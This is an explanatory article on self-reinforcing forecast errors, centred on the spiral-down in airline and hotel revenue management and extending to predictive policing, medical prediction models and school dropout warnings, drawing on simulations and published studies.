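Even with a correct forecast, the optimiser overvalues low-fare sales if it counts the whole fare as added revenue. On the same flight, lowering the cheapest fare from 800 to 600 dollars attracts 19.9 more passengers, who pay 11,940 in total. But the 56.9 passengers who would have paid 800 now pay 200 less each, which costs the airline 11,380. The airline gains only about 560 dollars, or 28 for each extra passenger.

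*Fare adjustment*, which Fiig developed at Scandinavian Airlines and Isler at Swiss, gives the optimiser this 28 in place of the 600. If Q(k) is the number of passengers when fare k is the lowest on sale, and TR(k) is total revenue, the adjusted fare is the marginal revenue

(TR(k) − TR(k−1)) / (Q(k) − Q(k−1)),

where k−1 is the next fare up. From the top, the six adjusted fares are 1,200, 428, 228, 28, −172 and −372. The last two are negative because opening those fares loses more from existing customers than it brings in from new ones, so the airline should never open them, even if seats will fly empty.

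Fiig and colleagues prove that the adjusted fares and demands form an equivalent problem in which the fare classes are independent. An airline can therefore keep its old optimiser and change only the inputs. For example, if demand at the top fare of 1,200 is normally distributed with a mean of 31.2 and a standard deviation of 11.2, Littlewood's rule protects 20 seats for that fare when it uses the second fare's unadjusted value of 1,000, and 35 seats when it uses the adjusted value of 428.

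When a class has both kinds of demand, the adjusted fare is a weighted average. If half of the extra demand at 600 dollars came from people who wanted that particular ticket, the airline would value the sale at 314 dollars, which is half of 600 plus half of 28.

### What the repairs earned

Fiig and colleagues tested both repairs in a simulated network where two airlines with separate hubs served 482 markets. The results below are for six fares with no restrictions, first with one airline alone and then with a competitor that kept the standard system. Revenue under the standard system is set at 100 in each case.

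| Airline's system | Revenue, alone | Seats filled, alone | Revenue, with competitor | Competitor's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100 | 85% | 100 | 100 |
| Q-forecasting | 115.8 | 85% | 110.0 | 102.0 |
| Q-forecasting and fare adjustment | 134.5 | 74% | 120.3 | 114.0 |

Q-forecasting filled almost exactly as many seats as before but sold more of them at higher fares. Fare adjustment raised revenue further by leaving seats empty. The standard system earned 74 per cent as much as the repaired one when the airline had no competitor, and 83 per cent as much when it had one. The fares and customers were the same, so this gap measures the revenue lost to the wrong model. It doesn't show how much of that loss came from refitting, because Fiig and colleagues didn't simulate an airline that kept the wrong model but stopped updating its forecasts.

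Competition reduced the gains because a passenger who found the cheap fare closed could often buy one from the other airline. The competitor filled 93 per cent of its seats, up from 84, and earned 14 per cent more without changing its system. It would presumably have gained less if both airlines had adopted the repairs.

Competition also removed the benefit of mild restrictions. When Fiig and colleagues added cancellation fees and no-refund rules to the cheaper tickets, an airline alone in the market earned 8.7 per cent more under the standard system, but an airline with a competitor earned no more than before. The lowest fare was nearly always open on one airline or the other, and for most passengers the saving outweighed the inconvenience of the restrictions.

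Belobaba reports a much smaller gain of 3.86 per cent for hybrid forecasting and fare adjustment in a network that mixed traditional and low-cost markets. That figure also includes the gain from switching from control of each flight separately to control of whole journeys, which is usually worth 1 or 2 per cent on its own. In Dar's simulations, hybrid forecasting alone added 1.7 to 2.6 per cent to the revenue of an airline that controlled each flight separately. Fiig and colleagues probably found a larger gain because they removed every advance-purchase and minimum-stay rule, so far more passengers could buy down.

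The test conditions also favoured the repairs. The people who invented fare adjustment and built the simulator helped run the tests. In the simulator, willingness to pay falls exponentially as the fare rises, and one of the main formulas for fare adjustment assumes the same shape.

### Sell-up rates from distorted records

Both repairs require knowing how many customers would pay each fare. Fiig and colleagues leave that to separate estimation methods, which have to use the same booking records that made the old forecasts wrong.

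An airline can fail to notice that its sell-up rate is wrong for as long as the lowest open fare stays the same. On the flight with 140 potential passengers, each increase of 200 dollars puts off 26 per cent of those still willing to buy. If the airline believes the figure is 45 per cent, it will calculate that 400 dollars is the best fare and, ignoring the limit on seats, receive about 104 bookings. To estimate total demand, it divides 104 by 0.55, the share of passengers it believes will pay 400 dollars, and gets 189 instead of 140. To forecast bookings at 400 dollars, it multiplies 189 by the same 0.55 and gets 104 again, so the forecast is right on every flight. The airline never tries 600 dollars because it expects only 57 bookings at that fare, though it would get 77 and earn 11 per cent more.

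Airlines vary their lowest open fare, but not always enough to estimate customers' willingness to pay. They need separate estimates for different stages of the booking period, since customers who book late will usually pay more. A system that has spiralled down also rarely closes its cheap fares. Boyer (2010), in *Statistical Methods for Forecasting and Estimating Passenger Willingness-to-Pay in Airline Revenue Management*, found that single markets often had too few observations for an estimate, while an estimate for the whole network was too general. Grouping markets with similar estimated willingness to pay provided enough data and raised revenue in the simulator.

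Boyer's results also suggest that higher revenue doesn't prove the forecasts are accurate. Hybrid forecasting predicted high-fare demand aggressively, which closed more of the low fares. This left seats for passengers who bought a higher fare when the lower one was closed, and also for people turned away from other flights. The system can profit from this second group even though its model doesn't describe them.

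Errors in these rates can be costly. *Optimizing Revenue Maximization and Demand Learning in Airline Revenue Management* (Gatti Pinheiro, Defoin-Platel and Regin, 2022) cites research in which a 20 per cent error in estimated price sensitivity reduced revenue by up to 4 per cent. A 4 per cent loss would equal the whole gain in Belobaba's mixed network, although the two figures come from different studies.

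When Eijken allowed for sell-up on the mixed flight, the protection level fell less sharply at a sell-up rate of 0.6 than at 0.5, but it still fell. Eijken also warns that a method can prevent the spiral but earn little.

### Shops that run out of stock

The records are easier to repair when the only problem is censoring. *Censored Data Forecasting* simulates a shop that restocks every night for a year. The shop sets a target share of days on which it should not run out, and orders enough to cover its forecast plus a safety margin. The standard forecast treats each day's sales as demand. The corrected forecast uses a Tobit model, which treats sales on a sold-out day as the minimum demand and estimates how much higher demand probably was.

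| Target | Achieved with standard forecast | Achieved with corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50.9% | 75.1% |
| 90% | 76.0% | 85.4% |
| 95% | 87.7% | 93.1% |
| 99% | 97.4% | 98.6% |

The spiral was worst at the lowest target because a shop that plans to run out more often holds less stock and so records less of its true demand.

At the 80 per cent target, the correction reduced lost sales from 3,522 units to 639. A version that also used hourly sales, which indicate how busy the day had been before the shelf emptied, reduced them to 393 and needed less surplus stock than the daily version.

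The shop's owner knows on which days the shelf emptied, and the amount customers want does not depend on how much is in stock. An airline cannot tell from a low-fare booking whether the passenger would have paid more, so it has to change what it offers to find out.

### Giving up revenue to learn

Gatti Pinheiro and colleagues simulate an airline that chooses among ten fares from 50 to 230 dollars for 22 flights on sale at once, each with about four potential customers. The airline knows how many customers arrive on average but has to estimate how quickly demand falls as the fare rises. It keeps only the last 22 days of sales data.

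Every customer who arrives is assumed to be willing to pay 50 dollars, so sales at that fare contain no information about price sensitivity. A standard system that overestimates this sensitivity may choose 50, learn nothing from the result and choose 50 again. When the best fare was 70, the standard system charged 50 about 40 per cent of the time.

The new method chooses how often to offer each fare by maximising

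expected revenue − η × (expected uncertainty about price sensitivity / estimated price sensitivity).

The weight η sets how much revenue the airline will give up for information. At zero, the method is identical to the standard system. As η rises, the airline more often offers the more informative fares, here mostly the higher ones. Its estimates improve, but beyond some point the experiments cost more than they earn.

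Gatti Pinheiro and colleagues scored revenue on a scale where choosing fares at random gets 0 and always charging the best fare gets 100. The standard system scored 71 and the new method 78. The advantage nearly vanished when the best fare was high, because the fare that earned the most was then also informative.

They found the best η by trying many values in the simulator, which a real airline could hardly do. They also gave every flight unlimited seats. The airline's model had the right form and only one unknown number, so the experiment deals with incomplete learning. It doesn't show that the same amount of price variation would be enough for an airline whose model had the wrong form.

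### Learning without a forecast of demand

Reinforcement learning does not need a demand model. The software tries different decisions, observes the revenue and gradually favours those that earned more. *Reinforcement Learning for Continuous-Time Jump Markov Decision Processes* (2026) applies this to pricing in a simulated airline network. Without knowing how demand depended on price, the software earned about as much as a benchmark policy that needs a known demand model, and 7.9 per cent more than another benchmark. But it learned over repeated simulated selling seasons, where its early mistakes lost no real money.

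Hotels have tried a more cautious version with real guests. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a system at China Lodging Group that learned how large a discount to offer and passed this one number to a conventional optimiser, which set the protection levels. Revenue per available room rose by an estimated 11.8 per cent across five pilot hotels.

In systems that combine the two approaches, a wrong model of customers can again do harm. *Choice-Model-Assisted Q-learning for Delayed-Feedback Revenue Management* (Shen and Jaillet, 2026) studies hotel pricing in a simulator based on 61,619 bookings. Guests may cancel or change a booking up to two weeks after making it, so the hotel doesn't immediately know how much revenue a price has brought in. One learner waits for the final revenue, while the other fills in the missing amount at once using a model of customer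 choice.

When the model was right, Shen and Jaillet found no significant difference between the learner with the model and the learner that waited. When demand or competition changed after training but the form of the model still held, the learner with the model did better in five of ten scenarios, by up to 12.4 per cent, and worse in two. When customers behaved in ways the model could not represent, such as splitting into two groups with different price sensitivities, the learner with the model earned 1.4 to 2.6 per cent less than the one that waited. Shen and Jaillet never refitted the choice model during these runs, so its errors could not reinforce themselves.

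## Records from airlines and hotels

Soon after 2000, the older airlines began to drop the restrictions that Belobaba's group removed in its simulations. They did so to keep their customers, who could compare fares online and buy tickets with few conditions from low-cost rivals. They still used seat-control systems that relied on the restrictions to separate fare classes. People who worked with these systems reported a spiral-down, and booking data show how many customers take the cheapest ticket available. But fares, competitors and the economy were changing at the same time, so these records are harder to interpret than a simulation.

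### Fares from Boston to Seattle

Belobaba illustrates the change with return fares between Boston and Seattle. In October 2001, American Airlines charged 2,262 dollars for an unrestricted economy ticket. In May 2004, American and Alaska Airlines both charged 929 dollars. The table gives the cheapest economy fare open to different travellers.

| Traveller | October 2001 | May 2004 |
|---|---|---|
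| Books 21 days ahead, stays over Saturday night | $458 | $374 |
| Books 21 days ahead, stays one weeknight | $2,083 | $374 |
| Books 14 days ahead, stays one weeknight | $2,083 | $456 |
| Books 7 days ahead, stays one weeknight | $2,083 | $683 |
| Books 3 days ahead | $2,083 | $827 |
| Books at the last minute | $2,262 | $929 |

For a trip booked three weeks ahead, the fare fell by 18 per cent for travellers who stayed over Saturday night and by 82 per cent for those who didn't. In 2001, American could leave its cheap classes open without selling them to midweek business travellers, because they did not qualify. In 2004, anyone booking three weeks ahead could buy any open class, so American could still charge that person 827 dollars only by closing the four cheaper classes. In a 2008 lecture, Belobaba concluded that main responsibility for maximising revenue had moved from the staff who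 set fares to the staff who control seats.

America West and some low-cost airlines had started the trend, and Delta later simplified its fares throughout the United States. In April 2005, its one-way economy fares from Boston to Atlanta ranged from 124 to 404 dollars, with no minimum stay. But Delta still required passengers to book the cheapest ticket 21 days ahead, and it refunded only the most expensive economy ticket. Belobaba noted in 2006 that very few fares were fully unrestricted in practice. The 45 per cent loss in his simulation without any restrictions is therefore an extreme that few airlines reached.

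### Overrides and rules of thumb

As fare restrictions were reduced, the older systems recorded more buy-down as low-fare demand. In November 2004, Belobaba told an industry advisory board at MIT that these systems would consistently underestimate high-fare demand unless airlines adjusted them for sell-up. Without adjustment, they filled planes but did not maximise revenue. He said many airlines were overriding them by hand.

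Belobaba was well placed to know, because airlines including Delta, Continental and Lufthansa funded his group's research and used it to develop their systems. But he did not name the airlines that used overrides or say how many did, and his own group was developing the fixes he recommended.

A similar account came from a software supplier. Boyd and Kallesen (2004), in *The science of revenue management when passengers purchase the lowest available fare*, discuss how the traditional models have to change when an airline can no longer separate its passengers, who choose mainly on price. By 2006, Boyd was chief scientist at PROS, which sells seat-control software. They illustrated their account with simulations, not airline records.

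Airline executives also doubted that small differences between tickets could support large differences in price. Garrow, Ferguson and colleagues report in *Expert opinions* that, at a conference in May 2006, a director at United Airlines suggested pricing the parts of a ticket separately. Bill Brunger, a former senior vice president at Continental, disagreed, saying that airlines' "products are too thin" and that the jumps in price between them were "pretty big".

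Airlines had a good reason to protect somewhat fewer seats after 2001, even with perfect forecasts. If Littlewood's rule is applied to the highest and lowest Boston–Seattle fares, the protection level is the 80 per cent quantile of high-fare demand at the 2001 fares and the 60 per cent quantile at the 2004 fares. For a forecast with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 10, the level falls from 48 seats to 42. A lower protection level therefore does not by itself show that a system was spiralling down.

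By 2008, according to Belobaba, many of the older airlines had gone back to controlling seats by rules because staff had lost faith in the forecasts. He called the habit "self-perpetuating" because people who grew comfortable with the rules became less willing to try new systems.

Overrides also change the data for the next forecast, since closing a cheap class early reveals some sell-up (customers buying a higher fare when the cheaper one is unavailable). A fixed rule is less informative, because an airline that always closes the same class two weeks before departure never finds out what would have happened if it had closed the class a week earlier.

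### How many customers take the cheapest ticket

Large-scale buy-down requires many customers who choose mainly on price. In *Network Revenue Management under a Spiked Multinomial Logit Choice Model*, Cao, Kleywegt and Wang show the bookings for one flight with up to eight fare classes. When all eight were open, the cheapest took more than 60 per cent of bookings, and the second-cheapest sold less than the class above it. When the airline closed the cheapest class, the second-cheapest took more than 60 per cent.

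The standard logit model of customer choice can't reproduce this pattern, because it assumes that closing one class leaves the relative popularity of the others unchanged. Cao and colleagues therefore use a model that gives extra appeal to whichever class is cheapest. They fitted both models to a market with more than 30 flights a day, using one month's bookings to predict the next month's. The model with the extra appeal predicted better in all ten months.

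A second airline's records show an even stronger preference for the cheapest ticket. Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues (2021), in *Organizational Structure and Pricing*, studied nearly 300,000 flights on 470 domestic routes of a large US airline over two years. They found that 91 per cent of customers bought the lowest fare available.

These percentages don't measure buy-down, because a customer who takes the cheapest ticket may be unwilling to pay any more. Cao and colleagues' comparison suggests that some people buy a more expensive ticket when the cheapest class closes. If the cheapest class's customers had all gone elsewhere and everyone else had chosen as before, the second-cheapest class would still have sold less than the one above it. But airlines tend to close cheap classes nearer departure, when different people are booking. The airline's website may also have influenced the choices,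 since it showed only the lowest fare in each cabin until the customer clicked to see the others.

Cao and colleagues also prove that a seller can spiral down with a model that lets customers switch between classes, if the model omits the extra appeal of the cheapest class. Suppose a seller with unlimited stock can offer tickets at 400 and 100. A fixed number of customers, less than a quarter of all arrivals, will buy the cheapest ticket on offer, whether it costs 400 or 100. The best policy is to sell only at 400.

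A seller who fits the standard logit model to sales at 400 will conclude that adding the cheaper ticket would attract enough new customers to raise revenue. Once the cheaper ticket is on sale, every buyer chooses it. Seeing no sales at 400, the seller lowers the estimate of the 400 ticket's appeal and so keeps the cheaper one on sale permanently. Revenue falls to a quarter of what it could have been.

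### Forecasts that analysts raised on purpose

At the airline that Hortaçsu and colleagues studied, one department chooses a menu of fares and another forecasts demand. A program then decides how many seats to sell at each fare. Its code has hardly changed in 25 years. It treats each flight separately and ignores the possibility that passengers will switch flights. Hortaçsu and colleagues argue that the program tends to undervalue the remaining seats, and they cite the 2006 spiral-down paper as proof that a similar program can do this even when passengers don't switch flights.

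They also had the airline's own estimates of how demand depends on price. According to these estimates, the lowest fare on the menu was too low in 98 per cent of the sample, meaning a higher fare would have earned more despite selling fewer tickets. *Researchers peer into the black box of airline pricing and find some surprises* (Walsh, 2023) quotes Natan explaining that the pricing team chose its menu without using the company's demand predictions.

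All the analysts in the forecasting department responded by raising their forecasts, so that the program would hold back more seats for higher fares. The forecasts exceeded actual demand by 15 per cent on average, by nearly 25 per cent early in the booking period and by 8 per cent close to departure. By its own estimates, the airline charged too little on 38 per cent of flights with the raised forecasts, compared with 98 per cent if it had always offered the lowest fare.

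Hortaçsu and colleagues found that, given the program and the fare menu, the department could not have increased revenue by changing how much it inflated these forecasts. An auditor who judged the forecasts only by their accuracy would have told the analysts to stop inflating them, which would probably have made the underpricing worse.

Raising every forecast by 15 per cent would stop some spirals but not others. On Eijken's mixed flight, if 15 per cent had been added to the average count before each refit, the protection level would have settled at about 57, close to the best level, instead of 41. On the sixty-seat flight, if the manager protects as many seats as the latest high-fare count, adding 15 per cent to each count only delays the fall to zero from the seventh flight to the twelfth.

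The real airline's forecasts already allowed for the effect of price, so it may not have faced either kind of spiral. Its forecasts were too high, whereas Belobaba had warned in 2004 of forecasts that were too low. The figures don't show whether the forecasts would have fallen from one refit to the next if the analysts had not adjusted them.

Part of the underpricing came from having only a few fares to choose from, sometimes more than 100 dollars apart. Walsh reports that by 2023 airlines were starting to try continuous pricing, which could give each of 100 seats its own price. That would let an airline raise a fare by a few dollars, but the price would still depend on a forecast of demand.

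### Hotels that changed their systems

Hotels adopted systems much like those of airlines, with the same assumption. Sierag, van der Rest and colleagues (2016), in *A Call for Exploratory Data Analysis in Revenue Management Forecasting*, write that hotel systems have traditionally treated demand for each rate class as independent of the other rates a guest could choose.

InterContinental Hotels Group replaced this approach. INFORMS's *Retail Price Optimization at InterContinental Hotels Group* (2011) explains that earlier systems assumed demand in each segment did not depend on price or on the other segments. The new software chose room rates using occupancy, guests' sensitivity to price and competitors' rates. The group had more than 4,300 hotels, according to Hospitality Net's *IHG Launches Price Optimization Module*. It had installed the software in 2,077 of them and reported a gain of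 2.7 per cent. Koushik, Higbie and Eister (2012), who described the system in an article with the same title as the INFORMS piece, worked for the hotel group and a consultancy, Revenue Analytics.

Carlson Rezidor, another hotel group, made a similar change in stages. According to *Carlson Rezidor Hotel Group Maximizes Revenue Through Improved Demand Management* (Pekgün, Menich and colleagues, 2013), the group introduced central demand forecasting at 600 US hotels in 2007. It then added software that set room rates using price sensitivity, competitors' rates, the number of rooms left and the company's rules. All its North American hotels were using the system by March 2011.

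The group measured the gain by comparing hotels that followed the system's advice with those that did not. The compliant hotels improved their revenue by 2 to 4 per cent relative to the others, worth more than 16 million dollars a year. Both sets of hotels went through the same recession, so the comparison removes at least part of its effect. But the hotels were not randomly assigned to comply. Well-run hotels may have been more willing to follow the software, and managers may have ignored it where its advice looked poor for their local market. Everyone who wrote the account had worked for the hotel group or for JDA, which supplied the software.

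Gains of 2 to 4 per cent are similar to those in Belobaba's simulations of repaired airline systems in mixed networks. But both hotel groups added competitors' prices at the same time as price sensitivity, so the gains don't show how much revenue the old assumption had cost or whether the old forecasts had been falling with each refit. To document a spiral, a hotel would have to publish its successive forecasts alongside the rates it made available and the bookings that followed.

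### Other reasons for falling fares

Belobaba argued in 2008 that unadjusted seat-control systems produce fuller planes and lower yields (the average revenue from carrying one passenger one mile). He showed the yields and load factors of the large US network airlines from 1995 to 2006. The yields were all between 11 and 13.5 cents, so they cannot have fallen by more than 19 per cent. The loss may have been much greater on some routes, but across the industry it was far smaller than the three-quarters fall in revenue on the sixty-seat flight.

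Recession, competition and online search could also have lowered yields. The effects of a recession are easiest to see at a business without a revenue manager, where nobody is adjusting a system in response to its forecasts. Sierag and colleagues examined five years of bookings at one such business, a 34-room hotel in the Dutch countryside. Reservations fell by 26.6 per cent between 2008 and 2012, which they attribute to the economic crisis. Revenue fell by 23.3 per cent, so revenue per reservation rose by about 4 per cent.

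In a spiral-down, rooms or seats would normally still sell, but at lower average prices. A recession would normally reduce the number of passengers, so it is hard to explain fuller planes and lower yields by a recession alone. Low-cost competition explains the combination more easily. When American cut its unrestricted Boston–Seattle fare by $1,333, it earned less from everyone who still bought that ticket, and the lower fares would also have attracted new passengers.

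Online search could produce the same combination by helping people find cheap tickets that the airline had always meant to sell. Garrow and colleagues report that most of the speakers at the 2006 conference agreed that the internet had made prices easier to compare and blurred the old divisions between customers. The effect may have differed between companies, since a Marriott vice president said that guests who booked on its website were no more sensitive to price than those who booked by phone.

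Bookings at one large US airline fit these explanations better than a spiral among business travellers. Belobaba compared its 2004 bookings with those from 2000 and found that customers had moved from travel agents to direct and online booking and were buying tickets earlier. Average fares fell in leisure markets but rose in business markets, where there were more high-fare customers who could have switched to cheaper tickets. But the comparison doesn't separate routes with simplified fares from the rest, so the average could hide a spiral on some business routes.

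Competition also lowered fares and led airlines to drop the restrictions that had kept their forecasting models roughly correct. Both changes could have caused losses. To separate their effects, a researcher would need one airline's forecasts, seat limits and bookings over many refits, preferably on routes where fares and competitors stayed the same.

Hortaçsu and colleagues had records of this kind, including the analysts' adjustments, but used them to study how the airline's departments set prices together. The airline supplied the data on condition that it remained anonymous and could delete confidential information from the paper. A spiral at this airline would be hard to trace from bookings alone, because analysts changed the forecasts before the program used them. The bookings therefore reflect the analysts' judgement as well as the model's errors.

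## Studies of policing, medicine, schools and lending

Like the airline's analysts, police officers, doctors, teachers and loan officers decide how to act on a prediction, and their actions affect the data used to train the next model. An error reinforces itself only if the prediction changes what people do, their actions change the data, and retraining on that data strengthens the error. Most studies in these fields have measured one of these steps and assumed or simulated the others.

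### Patrols and recorded crime

A police force that looks harder for crime in one neighbourhood will usually record more of it there, whether or not more takes place. *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018) gives an example that involved no software. New York's police made 1,851 arrests for possessing marijuana in public in 1994 and 39,212 in 2003, after a change of strategy moved their attention from the transit system and tourist areas to public housing. Arrests by the housing police rose from none to 3,769, while those by the transit police fell from 499 in 1995 to 57.

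PredPol, one of the largest American suppliers of software for planning patrols, published its algorithm. It divides a city into small squares and predicts the next day's crime rate in square n as

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)),

where μₙ is the square's background rate and the sum runs over the crimes recorded there at earlier times tᵢ. Each recorded crime raises the prediction at once, by an amount that θ and ω determine, and the increase then fades at rate ω. (The formula comes from models of earthquake aftershocks.) It has no term for how many officers were in the square when they recorded those crimes.

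Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, ran this algorithm on Oakland police records of drug crime. For comparison, they estimated where drug users lived by combining a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use varied little across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas. If the police had followed the algorithm throughout 2011, they would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

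That result doesn't involve a loop, because the records stayed the same wherever the algorithm sent patrols. Lum and Isaac therefore ran a second simulation, in which officers found 20 per cent more crime in every square they targeted and the extra crimes entered the next day's data. The gap between predictions for targeted squares and other squares grew wider than in the first run. But the 20 per cent was an assumption, and it also limits the loop. The increase doesn't compound, so a square that the algorithm picks every day still records only 20 per cent more crime than it otherwise would.

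### The urn model

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies a simpler system without this limit. One officer covers two areas. An urn represents the crime records, with one ball for each recorded crime, coloured by area. Each day the officer draws a ball, visits the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour. An area with 60 per cent of the records therefore gets 60 per cent of the visits.

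Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10 per cent of visits to A and 20 per cent of visits to B. Ensign and colleagues want patrols to match each area's share of crime, so B should get two thirds of the visits. The run below starts with 100 records for each area and averages out random variation.

| Visits so far | Records for A | Records for B | Share of visits going to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
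| 2,500 | 200 | 400 | 67% |
| 10,500 | 400 | 1,600 | 80% |
| 48,000 | 900 | 8,100 | 90% |
| 198,000 | 1,900 | 36,100 | 95% |

After 2,500 visits the split is correct, with B getting twice as many visits as A. But a visit to B is also twice as likely to find a crime, so B produces four fifths of the new records and its share of visits keeps rising towards 100 per cent.

Ensign and colleagues prove that the area with more crime eventually gets all the police visits, even if the crime rates are as close as 10 and 11 per cent. Their proof doesn't establish how long this takes. At those rates, if each area started with 100 records, it would take roughly 30 trillion visits before the area with more crime was getting nine tenths of them. The process is much faster if the system discards old records. In simulations based on the two areas of Oakland with the most recorded drug crime, each record had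 a 1 per cent chance of being deleted each day. Over 1,000 days, the simulated force moved towards sending every patrol to one area, which should have received 56.7 per cent of them.

If the two areas have equal crime rates, the split of patrols settles at a random value that depends on the starting records. If one area starts with 30 records and the other with 10, the first gets three quarters of the patrols on average across many runs. The data never show that the crime rates are equal, just as the data from the flight with demand equal to capacity confirmed any initial protection level.

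The paper's correction discards some of the records from heavily patrolled areas. When the officer finds a crime, the system keeps the record only with a probability equal to the other area's share of visits. Suppose B gets 800 of 1,000 visits, and the officer finds 160 crimes there and 20 in A. Keeping 20 per cent of B's records and 80 per cent of A's leaves 32 and 16, the correct ratio of two to one. Survey statisticians make a similar adjustment when they give less weight to people they were more likely to sample.

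Ensign and colleagues also tested the correction on PredPol's own algorithm in year-long simulations. The split of patrols varied widely from run to run without the correction, but fluctuated around the correct value with it. The method wouldn't help an area that patrols had already abandoned, since there would be no records left to reweight.

### Crimes that residents report

Police also learn about crime from residents, whose calls don't depend directly on where officers patrol. Suppose the system in the example with rates of 10 and 20 per cent gives these reports and patrol discoveries equal weight. By Ensign and colleagues' formula, B's share then levels off at 73 per cent, fairly close to the correct 67 per cent.

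Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, argue that most predictive policing systems learn from reported crimes such as burglary, not from arrests. They analysed a trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers received a patrol map drawn up by either an algorithm or a crime analyst, chosen at random. On days with the algorithm's map, they made about twice as many arrests in the marked squares. But those squares also had more crime, and arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third. The ethnic mix of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the two sets of days.

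The algorithm in this trial used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars, so the additional arrests did not feed into its predictions. At the usual amount of patrolling, crime fell by an average of 7.4 per cent with the algorithm's maps, which would tend to lower the next predictions for those squares. It fell by 3.5 per cent with the analysts' maps, but the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better. The trial can't show whether a loop built up over time, because days with the algorithm's maps and days with the analysts' maps added to the same crime records.

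Each side has pointed to weaknesses in the other's evidence. The Markup (2021) notes that Lum and Isaac did not use predictions that any police force had received, and that few independent studies exist because the companies haven't released their raw data. According to a copy of the article in the AI Incident Database, PredPol's founders carried out the Los Angeles research themselves.

In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied to the point about arrests by noting that the Oakland data included reports that had not led to an arrest, and that residents' willingness to report crime also varies between neighbourhoods. Lum added that the simulated loop doesn't depend on accurate estimates of drug use, because targeted patrols would make even a representative record unrepresentative.

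Residents' reports may depend only weakly on the number of police. Isaac cites a study of 26 large American cities by Steven Levitt, in which a 10 per cent increase in officers per head went with a 1.54 per cent increase in the reporting rate for household larceny. If the same relationship held between neighbourhoods, and the police assigned patrols in proportion to reports, an area with twice as much crime would end up with about 2.3 times as many patrols, a much smaller distortion than in the urn model. Police behaviour can also discourage reports. Isaac cites an estimate that minority neighbourhoods in Milwaukee made 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers beat a man named Frank Jude.

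### Treatment withheld from patients expected to do badly

Hospitals often judge a prediction model by how well it separates patients who will have some outcome from those who won't. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, counting ties as half. A model that ranks patients no better than chance scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

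Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that a model's AUC can rise because the model is harming patients. In their hypothetical example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to reduce overtreatment. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, then treats only patients with slow-growing tumours, because they have the better outlook. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients who would have benefited. Those patients then die sooner, as the model predicted, and its AUC rises.

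Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 70 survive six months with or without treatment. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive with treatment and 20 without. The second row of the table shows the opposite case, in which an alarm warns staff about the 100 high-risk patients on a ward that also has 100 low-risk patients. Staff gave no preventive treatment before the alarm was introduced, and the treatment they now give works well.

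| Use of the model | Outcome | Rate in the group whose care changes | Rate in the other group | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding radiotherapy | Survival | 40%, then 20% | 70% | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Acting on an alarm | Emergency | 40%, then 10% | 10% | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Using the first model causes 20 deaths, yet its AUC improves. The second model's AUC falls to no better than chance, even though using it prevents 30 emergencies. A hospital that relied on the AUC might therefore keep the harmful model and withdraw the useful one.

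Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that the first result holds beyond the example. They assume that doctors used to treat everyone alike and that the new decision depends on a single yes-or-no characteristic. If the treatment never does harm, withdrawing it from the group with the worse outlook can't lower the AUC, no matter how accurate the model was on the old records. In their numerical experiments, some harmful models raised the AUC by more than 0.1, and the harm did not require extreme treatment effects.

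A hospital could also check calibration by comparing predicted rates with actual ones. The radiotherapy model predicted 40 per cent survival for fast-growing tumours, but only 20 per cent of those patients survived, so this check would detect a change. It would also detect the change on the ward with the alarm, which was an improvement. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated both before and after deployment either didn't change anyone's treatment or changed it without affecting outcomes. Perfect calibration is therefore a poor goal for a model meant to improve care. The researchers also report that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring such models still concentrates on predictive performance.

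Their analysis covers a single deployment, without retraining. In the radiotherapy example, retraining would lower the prediction from 40 to 20 per cent, giving doctors more reason to withhold the treatment. The new prediction would match the next set of records exactly, so the model would have reached a fixed point. No patient with a fast-growing tumour would then receive the radiotherapy that could expose the mistake.

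The new records show the same 10 per cent risk in both groups, so retraining the alarm on them could make it switch off and on, like the hospital forecast that alternated between 0 and 1. To avoid this, the model would have to predict what would happen to each patient without treatment, which requires a record of who was treated.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues used no patient data, so their results show that such harm is possible, but not how often it occurs. Some real scores are meant to be used in the way their paper describes. For example, doctors use the Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook, because they expect treatment to be futile. Withholding treatment does no harm if that expectation is correct.

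### A warning system for schools in Wisconsin

Schools use dropout warnings to find students who need help, and if the help works, the predictions turn out wrong. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department gave schools a yearly score for each student in the middle grades, estimating the chance of finishing high school on time. The department labelled about 11 per cent of students high-risk and recommended that schools help them first. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) studied nearly a decade of these predictions and what happened to the students in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*.

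The study compared students whose scores fell just on either side of the cut-off for the high-risk label. These students were otherwise very similar, so a difference in graduation rates could be attributed to the label. The high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points compared with the moderate-risk label. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a decrease of 2.0 points to an increase of 11.6, so the label may have had no effect. Farina and Perdomo later cited the study as showing a discontinuous jump in graduation at the cut-off, a stronger claim than this interval supports.

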